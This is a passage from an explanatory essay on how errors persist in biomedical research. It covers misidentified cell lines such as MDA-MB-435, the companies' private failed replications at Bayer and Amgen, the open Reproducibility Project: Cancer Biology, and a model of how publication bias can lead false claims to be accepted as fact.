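In January 1976, researchers at the MD Anderson Hospital in Texas cultured the cells that became MDA-MB-435, taken from a 31-year-old woman with breast cancer. A geneticist explains in MPR News' *Mistaken identities plague lab work with human cells* (2014) that scientists adopted the line eagerly because its cells, unlike those of most other breast cancer lines, spread through laboratory animals much as breast cancer spreads in women. In 1992 the line was added to a US government panel of 60 lines for screening cancer drugs, as a breast cancer line.

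The first doubts came in 2000, when a survey of gene activity across the panel showed that MDA-MB-435 closely resembled the melanoma lines. Later tests found that it shared a donor with M14, a melanoma line from a man. The dispute continued because there were two ways to explain the evidence away.

MDA-MB-435 cells also produce some proteins typical of breast tissue, so they might be breast cancer cells that had begun to behave like melanoma. *Density-dependent lineage instability of MDA-MB-435 breast cancer cells* (2013) reported that the activity of a melanoma gene roughly doubled when the cells were crowded. Another possibility was that M14 might be the mislabelled line. A 2009 letter pointed out that MDA-MB-435 had two X chromosomes, consistent with a female donor. The letter had 159 citations by July 2017.

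Korch, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Authentication of M14 melanoma cell line proves misidentification of MDA-MB-435*, used old samples to settle which cell line had contaminated the other. The melanoma patient's surgeon had kept some of the patient's blood serum from 1973 and two vials of M14 frozen on 2 December 1975, seven weeks before the MDA-MB-435 cells were first cultured. If the 1975 cells matched both the serum and MDA-MB-435, M14 must have contaminated MDA-MB-435.

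The team compared 15 repeat sites and a sex marker, and the serum matched the cells. The serum had 30 distinct values at these sites, an early sample of MDA-MB-435 had 24, and 23 were common to both. The usual measure of a match is twice the number of shared values divided by the total in both samples, here 2 × 23/(30 + 24), or 85 percent. Laboratories generally accept 80 percent or more, since cells lose some of their DNA over years in culture. The cells had also lost most of their Y chromosome and apparently duplicated the X, so these male cells looked female. All 29 DNA profiles the team collected, including profiles of MDA-MB-435 from several laboratories, matched the man with melanoma.

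The exchange probably happened before 1982. The researchers who established the two lines published a paper together in 1979, so each laboratory may have had the other's cells. According to a 1982 record, the MDA-MB-435 culture had resembled the original tumour until a faster-growing, spindle-shaped cell appeared. Nobody took this as a sign of contamination at the time.

Korch and colleagues also examined 221 papers from 2013 to 2016 that mentioned the line in the title or abstract. In 123 of them, or 56 percent, the researchers still described it as breast cancer.

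### Why the experiments kept working

Suppose a laboratory reports that a drug stops breast cancer from spreading, based on experiments with MDA-MB-435. Ten other laboratories repeat the experiments with the same line and get the same result. If the drug has this effect on these cells, the repetitions will succeed whether or not it works against breast cancer. Because success is equally likely either way, ten successes do not change the odds that the claim about breast cancer is true.

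This is a shared error, a mistake made in both the original work and the later work, so comparing their results does not reveal it. The biased draws from Peirce's urn agreed with each other for the same reason. Repetition protects against errors that vary between laboratories, such as a bad batch of reagent or a lucky result, but it leaves a shared error just as likely as before. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a line is misidentified, and that a result from the wrong cells would also hold for the intended cancer half the time. Confidence in the claim should then never exceed 97.5 percent, however many laboratories repeat the experiment with that line. If the chance of misidentification is one in three, the highest of the older estimates, the limit is 83 percent.

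Dedicated direct replication therefore does not remedy this error. A conscientious replicator tries to match the original materials and may even ask the original authors for their cells, which makes the error more certain to carry over. Souren and colleagues write that data from lines already known to be false "can be reproduced, but are meaningless".

Repeating an experiment in a second cell line should help, but only if the two lines are really different. In one study, researchers using the prostate cancer line ALVA-31 repeated their experiments in PC-3, another prostate line, to rule out an effect peculiar to one type of cell, but ALVA-31 is actually PC-3. SMMC-7721, BGC-823 and HEp-2 are supposed to be liver, stomach and laryngeal cancer lines, but all three are HeLa, which came from one woman's cervical cancer. A researcher who gets the same result in all three may think it holds for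 several cancers after testing only one. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature journal retracts error-ridden cancer biology paper cited nearly 200 times* (2026) describes a liver cancer paper whose main line was SMMC-7721.

Replication can expose the error when only some stocks are wrong. If one laboratory contaminates its cells and others still have authentic ones, their results may differ and somebody may ask why. Authentic cells exist for 48 lines in the register, but as far as anyone knows, no laboratory has authentic cells of the other 560 that could produce a different result.

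An independent test of the shared assumption exposes such an error. A DNA profile, for example, can show whose cells a drug was tested on, though not whether the drug works. The gene survey of 2000 gives some support to the argument from use, since it was meant to describe the panel's lines and not to check their labels. But it could reveal the problem because it compared MDA-MB-435 with melanoma lines, which someone studying only breast cancer had no reason to do, and it came about two decades after the exchange.

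The false claim may finally cause a failure when the work moves from the dish to patients, as Haber's estimate did when he went to sea. Companies and hospitals have run drug trials based on work with misidentified cells. But cancer drugs fail in patients for many reasons, so few people would trace a failed trial to a mix-up in a culture dish years earlier.

### Counting the affected papers

Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, estimated how far such errors had spread. They looked for papers that used any of the 451 lines in the December 2016 register with no known authentic stock. For 255 of these lines, they found the paper that first described the line and collected every article that cited it. They also searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the names of all 451 lines in the 25 research fields where the citation search had found the most articles.

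By August 2017 the two searches had found 32,755 articles, a little under 0.8 percent of all research articles on cells. Horbach and Halffman estimated that half a million other papers, about a tenth of the literature on cells, cited them. Of the 32,755 articles, 57 percent had appeared since 2000, long after the warnings of Gartler and Nelson-Rees, and the yearly total kept growing after DNA profiling became available.

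These figures have errors in both directions. In random samples, 6.5 percent of the articles did not belong in the count, and Horbach and Halffman put the maximum at 10 percent. Removing 10 percent would leave about 29,500. But their search also missed papers that name the cells only in the methods section, and Souren and colleagues believe most papers that use the cells do this. Horbach and Halffman also excluded names with other common meanings, such as WISH, and did not search for alternative spellings.

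The half-million figure is weaker because it seems to come from adding up citations, and one paper can cite several of the articles. Many citations are also made in passing, so far fewer than half a million papers depend on the wrong cells. The number of articles grew, but so did the whole literature, so the growth does not mean that researchers had become more careless.

Horbach and Halffman also picked three cases at random and read the papers more closely:

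| Line | Supposed origin | Actual origin | Papers found | Published after the error was reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALVA-31 | Prostate cancer | PC-3, another prostate cancer line | 56 | 22 |
| F2-4E5 and three related lines | Thymus | Liver cancer | 69 | 43 |
| JCA-1 | Prostate cancer | Bladder cancer | 64 | 18 |

Only two of the 22 later papers on ALVA-31 and three of the 18 on JCA-1 mentioned the error. Researchers stopped using JCA-1 in 2009, eight years after the error was exposed, so the field may have corrected itself in that case. They were still using ALVA-31 in 2016, fifteen years after.

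Telling users directly may not work either. When the thyroid specialist Kenneth Ain learned that cell lines he had distributed were contaminated, he withdrew them and wrote to 69 investigators in 14 countries. Two of them replied, according to Discover's *The Dirty Little Secret of Cancer Research*.

### When the cells' origin does not matter

Many researchers reply that their conclusions would be the same whatever the cells were. Gartler himself made this point in 1968, and Horbach and Halffman accept that not all of the 32,755 articles contain critical errors. Where this is true, the misidentification does not weaken the argument from use, because there was no false finding to expose.

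The reply holds when the conclusion concerns something that human cells, or cancer cells, have in common. *Histone deacetylase activity mediates acquired resistance towards structurally diverse HSP90 inhibitors* (2017) used MDA-MB-435 to study resistance to a class of cancer drugs. It disclosed that others had reclassified the line as melanoma and explained that the line was used as a model of an advanced cancer cell, so readers can judge that argument. Confusing two lines from the same kind of tumour is also often harmless, as long as nobody counts them as two independent pieces of evidence.

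The reply fails when the conclusion names a tissue or a disease. Ralston and Haskayne (2026), in *Cell line authentication*, note that researchers still use WISH cells, which are HeLa, to study the amnion, the membrane around a fetus. HeLa cells come from a cervical cancer, so anything learned from them about the amnion is true only by luck. The reply also fails when a study compares tissues or when the donor's sex matters.

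A mislabeled cell line can mislead later researchers even when the original study's conclusion holds. Someone looking for a breast cancer model may choose MDA-MB-435, which is a melanoma line, because of a study whose result did not depend on the tissue. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Estimate: Nearly 33,000 papers include misidentified cell lines*, Horbach and Halffman say that nobody has a reason to resist a warning label if the error is harmless. With the correct label, much of the data would remain useful, and years of experiments on MDA-MB-435 could still inform melanoma research.

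### Whether tests and rules have helped

The *International Journal of Cancer* has a strict policy on cell line identity but still receives manuscripts that use the wrong cells. Between July 2018 and June 2021 it considered 747 manuscripts with data on 4,138 human lines. About 65 percent of the manuscripts arrived without valid proof of identity, and at least 5.2 percent of the lines were misidentified. More than half of the misidentified lines were already in a public database of problem lines, where authors could have looked them up by name.

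Souren and colleagues then followed 63 manuscripts with serious cell line problems that the journal had rejected. Other journals published 50 of them, and 45 of those still included data from the wrong cells, although the first journal's editors had told the authors about the problem. In five cases, the authors had renamed a cell line known to be misidentified. A strict journal can protect its own readers but cannot by itself keep such results out of the literature.

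Warnings seem to do more good when authors see them before publication. Some journals ask authors to give each line a Research Resource Identifier (RRID), which they look up on a website that flags misidentified lines. Babic, Capes-Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs*, used software to find cell line names in about two million papers. About 8.7 percent of the names were on the list of problem lines, compared with 3.3 percent in papers that used the identifiers. The journals that published those papers were no better than average overall, so journal quality does not explain the difference. Authors who use identifiers may still be more careful than others, and some may have dropped the suspect data after seeing the warning. Babic and colleagues also found that the share of problem lines in the literature rose until 2012 and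 then fell, though both trends were weak.

Ralston and Haskayne report more recent results from a commercial testing service in Britain. The service found that 4.7 percent of the established human lines customers sent for authentication in 2024 were misidentified, as were 2.4 percent of those sent in 2025. None of the misidentified lines was in the register, which suggests that the mistakes were new and made in the customers' own laboratories. Two years are too few to show a trend, and laboratories that pay for testing may be unusually careful or already suspect a problem.

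Nearly every laboratory should test its cell lines under the condition for checking first, *p* × *L* > *c*. Korch and Capes-Davis estimated that research on two HeLa-contaminated lines, HEp-2 and Intestine 407, cost $990 million and produced 9,894 papers, or about $100,000 per paper. If 5.2 percent of lines are wrong and using a wrong line makes a $100,000 project worthless, the expected loss is about $5,200, far more than a DNA profile costs. But funders and later readers bear that loss, not the laboratory, because its experiments still work and its papers still appear.

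DNA profiles also cannot help with cell lines that may not exist. Oste, Pathmendra and colleagues (2024), in *Misspellings or "miscellings"*, examined 420 papers that mention any of eight names they could not match to a known line. In 235 of them, researchers treated seven of the names as real, independent lines. These include BGC-803 and MGC-823, which look like misspellings of BGC-823 and MGC-803, two well-known lines that are contaminated with HeLa. Nobody seems to have published an account of establishing any of the seven. Some authors claimed to have DNA profiles for them, but the team could not find any. Richardson (2024), who worked on the study, points out that other scientists cannot reproduce experiments on such cells. An attempt at direct replication would therefore reveal a problem. The team notified the journals, but most of the papers remain uncorrected, according to follow-up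 data in Byrne's *Post-publication corrections in preclinical cancer research*.

A reader can sometimes catch the error from a paper's published images. In October 2026 Sholto David, who investigates errors in published research, listed 20 common lines that cannot make a particular protein because the gene is missing or damaged. He then searched for papers whose images showed that protein anyway and found 221, as Wen Lele (2026) reports in *Science "Detective" Finds "Impossible Proteins" in Hundreds of Papers*. In 49 of them, researchers reported caspase-3 in the breast cancer line MCF-7, which lacks the gene for it. Other scientists had warned about this specific error in 2009.

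David did not sample papers at random, so his count doesn't show how common the problem is. The cause also varies. The cells may have been another line, or the antibody used to detect caspase-3 may have stuck to a different protein of the same weight. Researchers who saw a band in the expected place would have thought the experiment had worked. Paper mills, companies that sell fake research, may have made up some of the papers.

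## Failures that stay private: drug companies and academic findings

Research on misidentified cells can continue for decades because the experiments keep working. A drug company has good reason to look for errors early, because a drug based on a false finding will probably fail in patients. If use exposes false findings anywhere in biology, it should do so in drug development. But premise 4 of the argument from use also requires that others who might rely on the finding learn of the failure, and a company gains little by telling them.

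### Why a company repeats the experiment

Many drug projects begin with a target, usually a protein that seems to play a part in a disease and that a drug might block or activate. Companies find many of their targets in academic papers. In *Managing risks in drug discovery* (2016), Kannt, who worked for the drug company Sanofi, and Wieland write that a project may last more than 12 years and cost several hundred million euros, and that over 99 percent of projects never produce an approved drug. They consider it mandatory to repeat the studies behind a project before starting it.

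The company does this because it wants to use the finding, much as BASF did before paying Ostwald. At Bayer, the scientists who repeated published work also had to develop laboratory tests that other departments could run and that chemists could use to compare compounds. A result that appears in only one strain of mice is of little use for this, even if the original paper reported it accurately. Companies therefore require more of a finding than a replicator who only wants to know whether it is true. They also ignore any finding they don't want to develop, however important it is to other researchers.

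### What Bayer and Amgen found

In 2011 three Bayer scientists reviewed the company's early projects from the previous four years in cancer, women's health and cardiovascular disease. They sent the heads of the laboratories involved a questionnaire asking which published data each project relied on, what Bayer's own experiments had shown, and what had happened to the project. Twenty-three heads replied, with data on 67 projects, 47 of them in cancer. The reviewers sorted the projects by how well Bayer's data agreed with the published data, from complete agreement, through agreement on the main results or on the most relevant hypothesis, to inconsistencies that ended the project. The reviewers gave no numerical threshold for agreement.

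The published data agreed completely with Bayer's in only 20 to 25 percent of the projects. In almost two-thirds, inconsistencies either delayed the project considerably or, in most cases, led Bayer to drop it. Findings from prestigious journals did no better than others. More surprisingly, findings that several independent groups had published did no better either. Publication bias may be part of the reason. As far as the reviewers knew, nobody had retracted any of the original studies or suspected them of being flawed.

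The American company Amgen had an even lower success rate. Begley and Ellis (2012) report in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* that over about a decade, Amgen scientists tried to confirm the findings of 53 "landmark" papers before pursuing related work. They succeeded with six, or 11 percent. Glenn Begley had headed the company's cancer research.

When Amgen's scientists could not reproduce a finding, they tried to contact the original authors, discuss the discrepancy and exchange reagents. They sometimes repeated experiments under the authors' direction, occasionally in the authors' own laboratory. Few academic laboratories would do this for a finding they merely hoped to use. These checks make bad technique a less likely explanation for the failures, so premise 3, that users trace a failure to the finding, is more likely to hold here than in most of biology.

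Begley described one such discussion to a reporter, whose story ran on Fox News as *In cancer science, many discoveries don't hold up*. Begley told the lead scientist on a paper that Begley's team had done the experiment 50 times without getting the published result. The scientist answered that his laboratory had tried it six times, got the result once, and published it because it made the best story. If the effect really appeared in one try out of six, the chance of missing it 50 times in a row would be about 1 in 9,000, since (5/6)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00011.

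### What the companies kept to themselves

Neither company named the papers, in Amgen's case partly because some authors had insisted on confidentiality before they would help. According to Fox News, the agreements barred Amgen's scientists from disclosing data that contradicted the original findings. A blog post, *Research standards, reproducibility and disclosure* (2013), says *Nature* explained this to its readers a month after publishing Begley and Ellis's article. The blogger was less troubled by the missing names than by the idea that academics could demand secrecy in return for helping others reproduce their work, and wondered which universities allowed it.

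These agreements bring two premises of the argument from use into conflict. Amgen needed the original materials and advice to be confident that the fault lay in the finding, as premise 3 requires. To get them, its scientists sometimes had to promise confidentiality, which defeats premise 4. A less careful company that did without them could have named the papers freely, but its failures would have been weaker evidence.

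Begley and Ellis used citation counts from May 2011 to compare the papers that Amgen could confirm with those it could not. They grouped the papers by the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often its recent articles are cited.

| Journal impact factor | Papers tested | Average citations if not confirmed | Average citations if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 | 21 | 248 | 231 |
| 5 to 19 | 32 | 169 | 13 |

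The 47 unconfirmed papers had roughly 9,300 citations in total. The large gap in the second row is weak evidence that unreliable papers attract more citations, because Amgen confirmed only six papers in all and one of the unconfirmed papers had 1,909 citations. Without that paper, the average of 169 would fall to a little over 100. The table also doesn't separate citations made before Amgen's attempts from those made after, and many of the citations were probably made in passing.

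Begley and Ellis provide better evidence of reliance when they describe what followed some of the papers. A few had given rise to whole fields, with hundreds of later papers that extended parts of the original work without testing its basis. Some of the research had also led to clinical trials, so patients had probably volunteered for treatments that would not work. These researchers and patients could not learn of Amgen's failed replications because the company kept them private.

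Keeping a failed replication private may suit the company, but it can lead other laboratories to repeat the work. Suppose each laboratory that fails to reproduce a finding has a 10 percent chance of publishing the failure. On average, ten laboratories will have failed by the time one publishes. Bayer's attempts sometimes took three or four people six to twelve months, or 1.5 to 4 person-years. At that rate, the ten laboratories would spend 15 to 40 person-years on a question the first had already answered. If each had a 50 percent chance of publishing, the average would be two laboratories.

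Companies also sometimes withhold results that support an academic finding. *Segregate Assessment of Data Validity from the More Complex Issue of Fraud* (2025) describes a case involving COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers. Academic researchers had found that the drugs reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that helps keep blood vessels open, and suggested that this could harm the heart and circulation. The drugs' sponsors successfully replicated the work early on, but they had a commercial reason to keep the replication private. They never published the results, and they publicly disputed the researchers' findings.

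### Objections to the two reviews

Outsiders have to take the companies' figures on trust. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* (2014) objects that neither company disclosed which effects it tested, how it chose them, what methods it used or what data it obtained. Nobody outside Amgen can therefore check whether the 47 papers really failed to replicate or whether its scientists made mistakes in some of the attempts.

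Amgen counted a finding as "non-reproduced" if it was not robust enough to support a drug programme, and its scientists also tested findings in experimental models that the original papers had not used. A paper could accurately report an effect in one kind of tumour and still fail this test. The 47 papers therefore reported findings that Amgen could not use, but those findings were not necessarily false.

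Amgen also deliberately chose papers that reported something completely new, and surprising claims are more likely to be wrong. But selection alone could explain the 11 percent only if hardly any of the ideas tested were true. Suppose the original experiments had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false positive. For only 11 percent of positive results to be real, fewer than one in a hundred of the ideas tested would have to be true. Poor methods are a more likely part of the explanation. Begley and Ellis report that in the studies they could not reproduce, researchers often knew which samples had been treated when they analysed the data, and frequently presented the result of a single experiment.

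The failures might also reflect changed conditions. The cancer biologist Phil Sharp told the reporter that a cancer cell can respond differently under different conditions. Bayer's review gives some evidence against this as a general explanation. Findings that held up usually did so in other models too, and those that failed often did so even when Bayer copied the published procedure exactly. But the numbers were small, and Bayer's scientists acknowledged that other laboratories might be unable to reproduce Bayer's results.

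The papers that shocked Begley and Ellis had averaged around 200 citations, and some had started whole fields. A writer for Science-Based Medicine was surprised that the two were so shocked, arguing that research at the frontier is messy and that the vast majority of new studies fade into obscurity anyway. That may be true of most papers, but it describes this group poorly.

### A replication project in the open

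The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology answered some of these objections by repeating published experiments in public. Between 2013 and 2020, its team tried to replicate 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published from 2010 to 2012. Before each experiment, the team submitted the protocol and analysis plan to the journal *eLife* for peer review. If the reviewers approved them and the team followed them, the journal was supposed to publish the results whatever they were.

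Errington, Denis and colleagues set out to repeat 193 experiments but completed only 50, from 23 papers, as they report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021). None of the 193 was described fully enough for the team to design a protocol without asking the original authors. For 32 percent of the experiments, those authors did not reply or were no help. Once work began, most of the protocols needed changes, and the team could make all the changes in fewer than half of those protocols.

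The results appeared in Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*. The original papers had reported positive effects for most of the comparisons, and among those with numerical data the median effect in the replications was 85 percent smaller. How many succeeded depends heavily on the criterion:

| Criterion for a positive effect | Share that met it |
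|---|---|
| Replication effect in the same direction | 79% |
| Pooled original and replication data significant | 62% |
| Replication significant and in the same direction | 43% |
| Original effect within the replication's 95% confidence interval | 18% |
| Replication effect at least as large as the original | 3% |

If the replications had been consistent with the original results, about 87 percent should have been significant in the same direction, but only 43 percent were. When an effect counted as replicated if it met most of five criteria, 40 percent of positive effects replicated, as did 80 percent of effects originally reported as showing no relationship, for a combined rate of 46 percent. Szabo (2026), in *How to build reproducibility into scientific publishing*, writes that large preclinical replication efforts have reported failure rates of 80 percent or more. The cancer project's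 failure rate is that high only on the strictest criteria in the table.

The difference between Amgen's 11 percent and the project's 46 percent therefore doesn't show that one sample of papers was four times as reliable as the other. The project's results support the companies' general complaint that published effects in this field are often weaker than they look, but they don't confirm either company's figure.

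Publishing the protocols in advance also made it harder to explain away a failure. One replication tested whether Ewing's sarcoma, a cancer that usually starts in bone, is sensitive to drugs called PARP inhibitors. The team could not get all the original cell lines, so it proposed others from the same disease, and the reviewers did not object. When the replication found no significant effect, the reviewers suggested that the different cells might be the reason and asked the team to call the result inconclusive. The reviewers may have been right, but anyone can read the protocol and the reviews and decide. Outsiders could not do that when an author told Amgen "you didn't do it right".

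*eLife* accepted 17 of the 18 completed replication studies, and the team posted the other online. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes the replications that the team started but could not finish. Errington and his colleagues are careful about what a single failed replication means, and write that they have a definitive understanding of "precisely zero" of the original findings. A company rarely needs a definitive understanding, because it only has to decide whether to invest.

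This openness took time. The project's studies took an average of 197 weeks from the selection of the paper to the acceptance of the results, whereas Bayer's projects usually lasted six to twelve months. A defender of the argument from use could fairly say that the companies learned sooner, but each company learned only for itself, while the project's results are available to every laboratory and patient group.

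The project spent about $53,000 per experiment and had selected an average of 3.6 experiments per paper, so checking a paper would cost about $190,000. Begley spoke of betting $1 million to $5 million on an observation. Checking first is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *c*, which means before a $1 million bet if the chance that the finding is false exceeds 19 percent, and before a $5 million bet if it exceeds 4 percent. If five laboratories would each bet $1 million on the same finding, a public check would be worthwhile for them together if that chance exceeded about 4 percent, but none of them would pay for it alone unless the chance exceeded 19 percent.

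### Later disclosures

Amgen eventually published some of its failed replications. In February 2016, the biochemist Bruce Alberts and Amgen's Alexander Kamb announced a new section of the online platform *F1000Research* for attempts to reproduce biomedical findings. In *Publishing confirming and non-confirming data*, Alberts and Kamb (2016) write that science is self-correcting at its core but that the process needs improvement, because scientists learn of failures to confirm a finding much less often than they learn of the original positive results. They wanted companies to publish both successful and failed replications, with the methods and underlying data.

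Amgen opened the section with three papers. BioSpace's *Amgen Releases Secret Data on Three Failed Studies to Confirm Findings* reports that one concerned a 2012 claim that the cancer drug bexarotene could reverse signs of Alzheimer's disease in mice, another a 2010 claim that blocking the enzyme Usp14 helps cells break down toxic proteins, and the third a protein called Gpr21. Amgen's results appeared four years after the bexarotene claim and six years after the Usp14 claim. Others had already publicly questioned the bexarotene study. According to Editage, Kamb said that none of the three papers was related to the 53 cancer papers of 2012. The 47 of those that Amgen could not confirm are still unnamed.

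No drug company seems to have published a review like Bayer's or Amgen's in the last few years. The 2025 article on COX-2 inhibitors states that companies' internal replications rarely reach peer review. It adds that secrecy can hurt the company too, because a replication may fail through the replicator's own mistake, which nobody outside the company can point out.

Other researchers also keep failures to themselves. In a 2024 survey, *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research*, 724 respondents had failed at least once to replicate another team's study, while 156 had succeeded every time they tried. Of everyone who had attempted such a replication, 25 percent had no plans to publish it. Some of the rest may not publish either, since journals can reject their papers.

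### Whether word gets round

Defenders of organic correction can accept that companies rarely publish failures and still believe premise 4, because other scientists may hear about a failure at a conference or from a former colleague. A genomics researcher told Peterson and Panofsky that when scientists publish irreproducible data, "then people find out". An immunologist thought it becomes clear over time which results are reproducible. Private warnings can also travel faster than a paper, and a scientist may say things over breakfast that would never get past a lawyer or a journal's reviewers.

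Some evidence suggests that such warnings reached investors. Before Bayer published its review, early-stage venture capital firms already had an unspoken rule that an industrial laboratory would be unable to repeat at least half of published studies, even those from the best journals. But this rule gives only a general failure rate, so an investor who believes it still doesn't know which studies to avoid and has to pay for a new check of each one.

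More specific warnings travel through personal contacts, so they are most likely to reach established scientists in well-connected laboratories. Doctoral students choosing a first project, scientists moving in from another field, and laboratories in countries that send few people to the main conferences may have no such contacts. They depend more on the published literature, which gives them little help in identifying unreliable results. Citations did not reveal which papers Amgen would fail to confirm. At Bayer, neither the journal's prestige nor the number of groups reporting a result was a useful guide. Close reading would not have revealed that one laboratory got its result only once in six tries, because the laboratory left the other five out of its paper.

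Outsiders can't learn much about a finding from a company's silence. When a finding holds up, it may eventually lead to an approved drug. In 2003 researchers linked mutations in the gene for a protein called PCSK9 to inherited high cholesterol, and by 2015 regulators had approved drugs that block it. When a company drops a target, however, the reason may be a patent problem, a competitor or a change of strategy, all of which Kannt and Wieland list among the common reasons projects end. A scientist who notices that nobody is developing a drug for a promising target could reasonably conclude either that the original finding is false or that the target is an opportunity.

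Rumours are also hard to correct. If a company publishes a failed replication, the original authors can examine the methods and reply, and another laboratory can look for the reason. None of them can do this with a rumour that somebody at Amgen couldn't get the experiment to work. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compare preclinical research to a diagnostic machine that recommends which treatments to test in patients. They point out that nobody knows how well it handles the treatments it rejects. Private failures make this harder to find out.

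Patients have the most to lose when failures stay private, and they are among the least likely to hear rumours of them. The ALS Therapy Development Institute, a non-profit company, tested more than 100 potential drugs for the nerve disease ALS in mice. As Errington and colleagues recount, earlier studies had reported that the drugs slowed the disease in the same kind of mouse, but the institute found that none of them did. Eight had also failed in clinical trials involving thousands of people. A trial volunteer can ask the doctor about the published evidence, but the doctor may not know about failures that other laboratories kept private.

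Begley and Ellis suggested that journals tag important papers to show whether others had confirmed the main findings. Newcomers and doctors would then learn some of what insiders know, without a retraction or an accusation. The tags would still depend on laboratories reporting failed replications, which Amgen's scientists could not do for papers covered by the confidentiality agreements they had signed.

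## How false claims become accepted facts

Publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour positive results, also distorts the published evidence. Researchers can test a false claim many times and grow more confident in it because many of the failed tests go unpublished.

The last stage is canonization, when researchers treat a claim as an established fact that needs no further testing. Textbooks and reviews then present it without alternatives, and journal editors see little point in publishing another study that confirms it. If the argument from use is right, false claims should seldom reach this stage.

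### A model of acceptance and rejection

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that tests a single claim until it accepts or rejects it. The tests need not be direct replications. One of the paper's examples is the claim that the enzyme Dicer starts RNA interference, a process by which cells silence genes. Laboratories tested different parts of this claim in flies, yeast, plants, mice and human cells. The model therefore applies to much of the work that builds on a claim, as well as to replications.

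It has four steps:

1. A laboratory runs a test. If the claim is false, the test still gives a positive result with probability α, the false positive rate. If the claim is true, the test gives a negative result with probability β, the false negative rate.
2. The laboratory publishes every positive result, but publishes a negative result only with probability ρ₀.
3. Readers update their belief by Bayes' rule, using the stated values of α and β. They make no allowance for the negative results they cannot see.
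4. Testing continues until belief rises above an upper threshold, such as 99.9 percent, or falls below a lower one, such as 0.1 percent. The community then accepts or rejects the claim.

The arithmetic is simplest in log odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the probability that readers give the claim. On this scale every published positive result moves belief up by the same step, and every published negative result moves it down by another:

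d₁ = ln((1 − β)/α)

d₀ = ln(β/(1 − α))

With a false positive rate (α) of 0.05 and a false negative rate (β) of 0.2, a positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16, and a negative result divides them by 4.75. In log odds, these steps are about 2.77 and −1.56. Three positive results in a row take a reader from even odds to about 4,100 to 1, past the 99.9 percent threshold.

### The break-even rate

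Suppose laboratories test a false claim 400 times with a 5 percent false-positive rate, and publish every positive result but only one in twenty negative results. They publish 20 positive results and 19 of the 380 negative ones. When every positive result is published, the share of published tests of a false claim that are positive is α/(α + (1 − α)ρ₀), where α is the false-positive rate and ρ₀ is the share of negative results published. Here that share is about 51 percent. Readers expect 5 percent if the claim is false and 80 percent if it is true, so they take this record as strong support. With these error rates, their belief in the claim keeps rising as long as more than 36 percent of published tests are positive.

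Readers who knew the publication rate would draw the opposite conclusion. If the claim were true, nearly 99 percent of published tests would be positive. Each published negative result should therefore divide the odds that the claim is true by about 39, while each positive result should less than double them.

To find how many negative results the community must publish, compare the average movement in each direction. Each test of a false claim pushes belief up by α·d₁ on average, and down by (1 − α)·ρ₀·|d₀|. The two cancel when

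ρ₀* = α·d₁/((1 − α)·|d₀|)

Below this rate, belief in a false claim drifts upward. The rate depends heavily on the quality of the tests.

| Tests | Positive result multiplies odds by | Negative result divides odds by | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05, β = 0.2 | 16 | 4.75 | 0.09 |
| α = 0.05, β = 0.4 | 12 | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| True α = 0.25, reported as 0.05; β = 0.2 | 16 | 4.75 | 0.59 |

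The last row represents p-hacking and similar practices. Readers assume that a false claim has a one-in-twenty chance of producing a positive result, when the chance is really one in four. Laboratories therefore have to publish most of their negative results to keep belief in a false claim from rising. Nissen and colleagues found that the community will still sometimes accept a false claim even if laboratories publish all their negative results.

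### Negative trials of antidepressants

It is usually impossible to measure ρ₀, because nobody has a list of the unpublished results. Antidepressants are an exception. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must report their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so researchers can compare the FDA's files with the journals. Nissen and colleagues cite a comparison of 74 trials in which companies had published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials as negative. (The FDA considered the other 12 questionable.)

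The rate for negative trials is about 0.13 times the rate for positive ones. That ratio falls between the first two rows of the table. A field with these publishing habits would tend to correct a false claim if its tests had 80 percent power, but would tend to entrench it if they had 60 percent.

That comparison understates the problem, because the companies also published five of the 24 negative trials as if they were positive. If laboratories treated a false claim the same way, with honest tests at 80 percent power, about two-thirds of the published results would be positive, well above the 36 percent at which belief starts to rise. If those five trials had gone unpublished instead, the share would be 29 percent. Presenting a failure as a success is more damaging than hiding it, because it adds a positive result to the record as well as removing a negative one.

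De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, extended the set to 105 trials and tracked how the negative ones were published and cited. The FDA regarded 52 of the trials as negative or questionable. Companies published 25 of these, but ten of the 25 appeared positive because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a better one. Most of the other 15 articles made their results sound better than they were. Only four of the 77 published trials stated plainly that the drug did no better than placebo. Positive trials were also cited about three times as often as negative ones.

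Companies can also publish a trial without revealing its result. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* reports that of the 74 older trials, nine were unpublished and 23 appeared only in articles that combined several trials. Few of these articles compared the drug's effectiveness with placebo, which is what the trials were designed to test.

These habits have improved. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that companies had transparently reported 7 of 15 negative trials of four newer drugs, or 47 percent, compared with 11 percent for older drugs. Journals and US law had begun to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes a missing trial easier to notice. The newer drugs also outperformed placebo in the FDA's data, by 0.24 standard deviations against 0.29 in the journals,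 so the claim that antidepressants work is not a falsehood that became accepted as fact. The trials do show how researchers and companies treat unwelcome results, and most fields have no regulator keeping a complete list of studies.

### Why demanding more evidence may not help

In the model, requiring more evidence before accepting a claim helps only if laboratories publish negative results at a rate above the break-even point. Below that rate, stricter standards can make matters worse.

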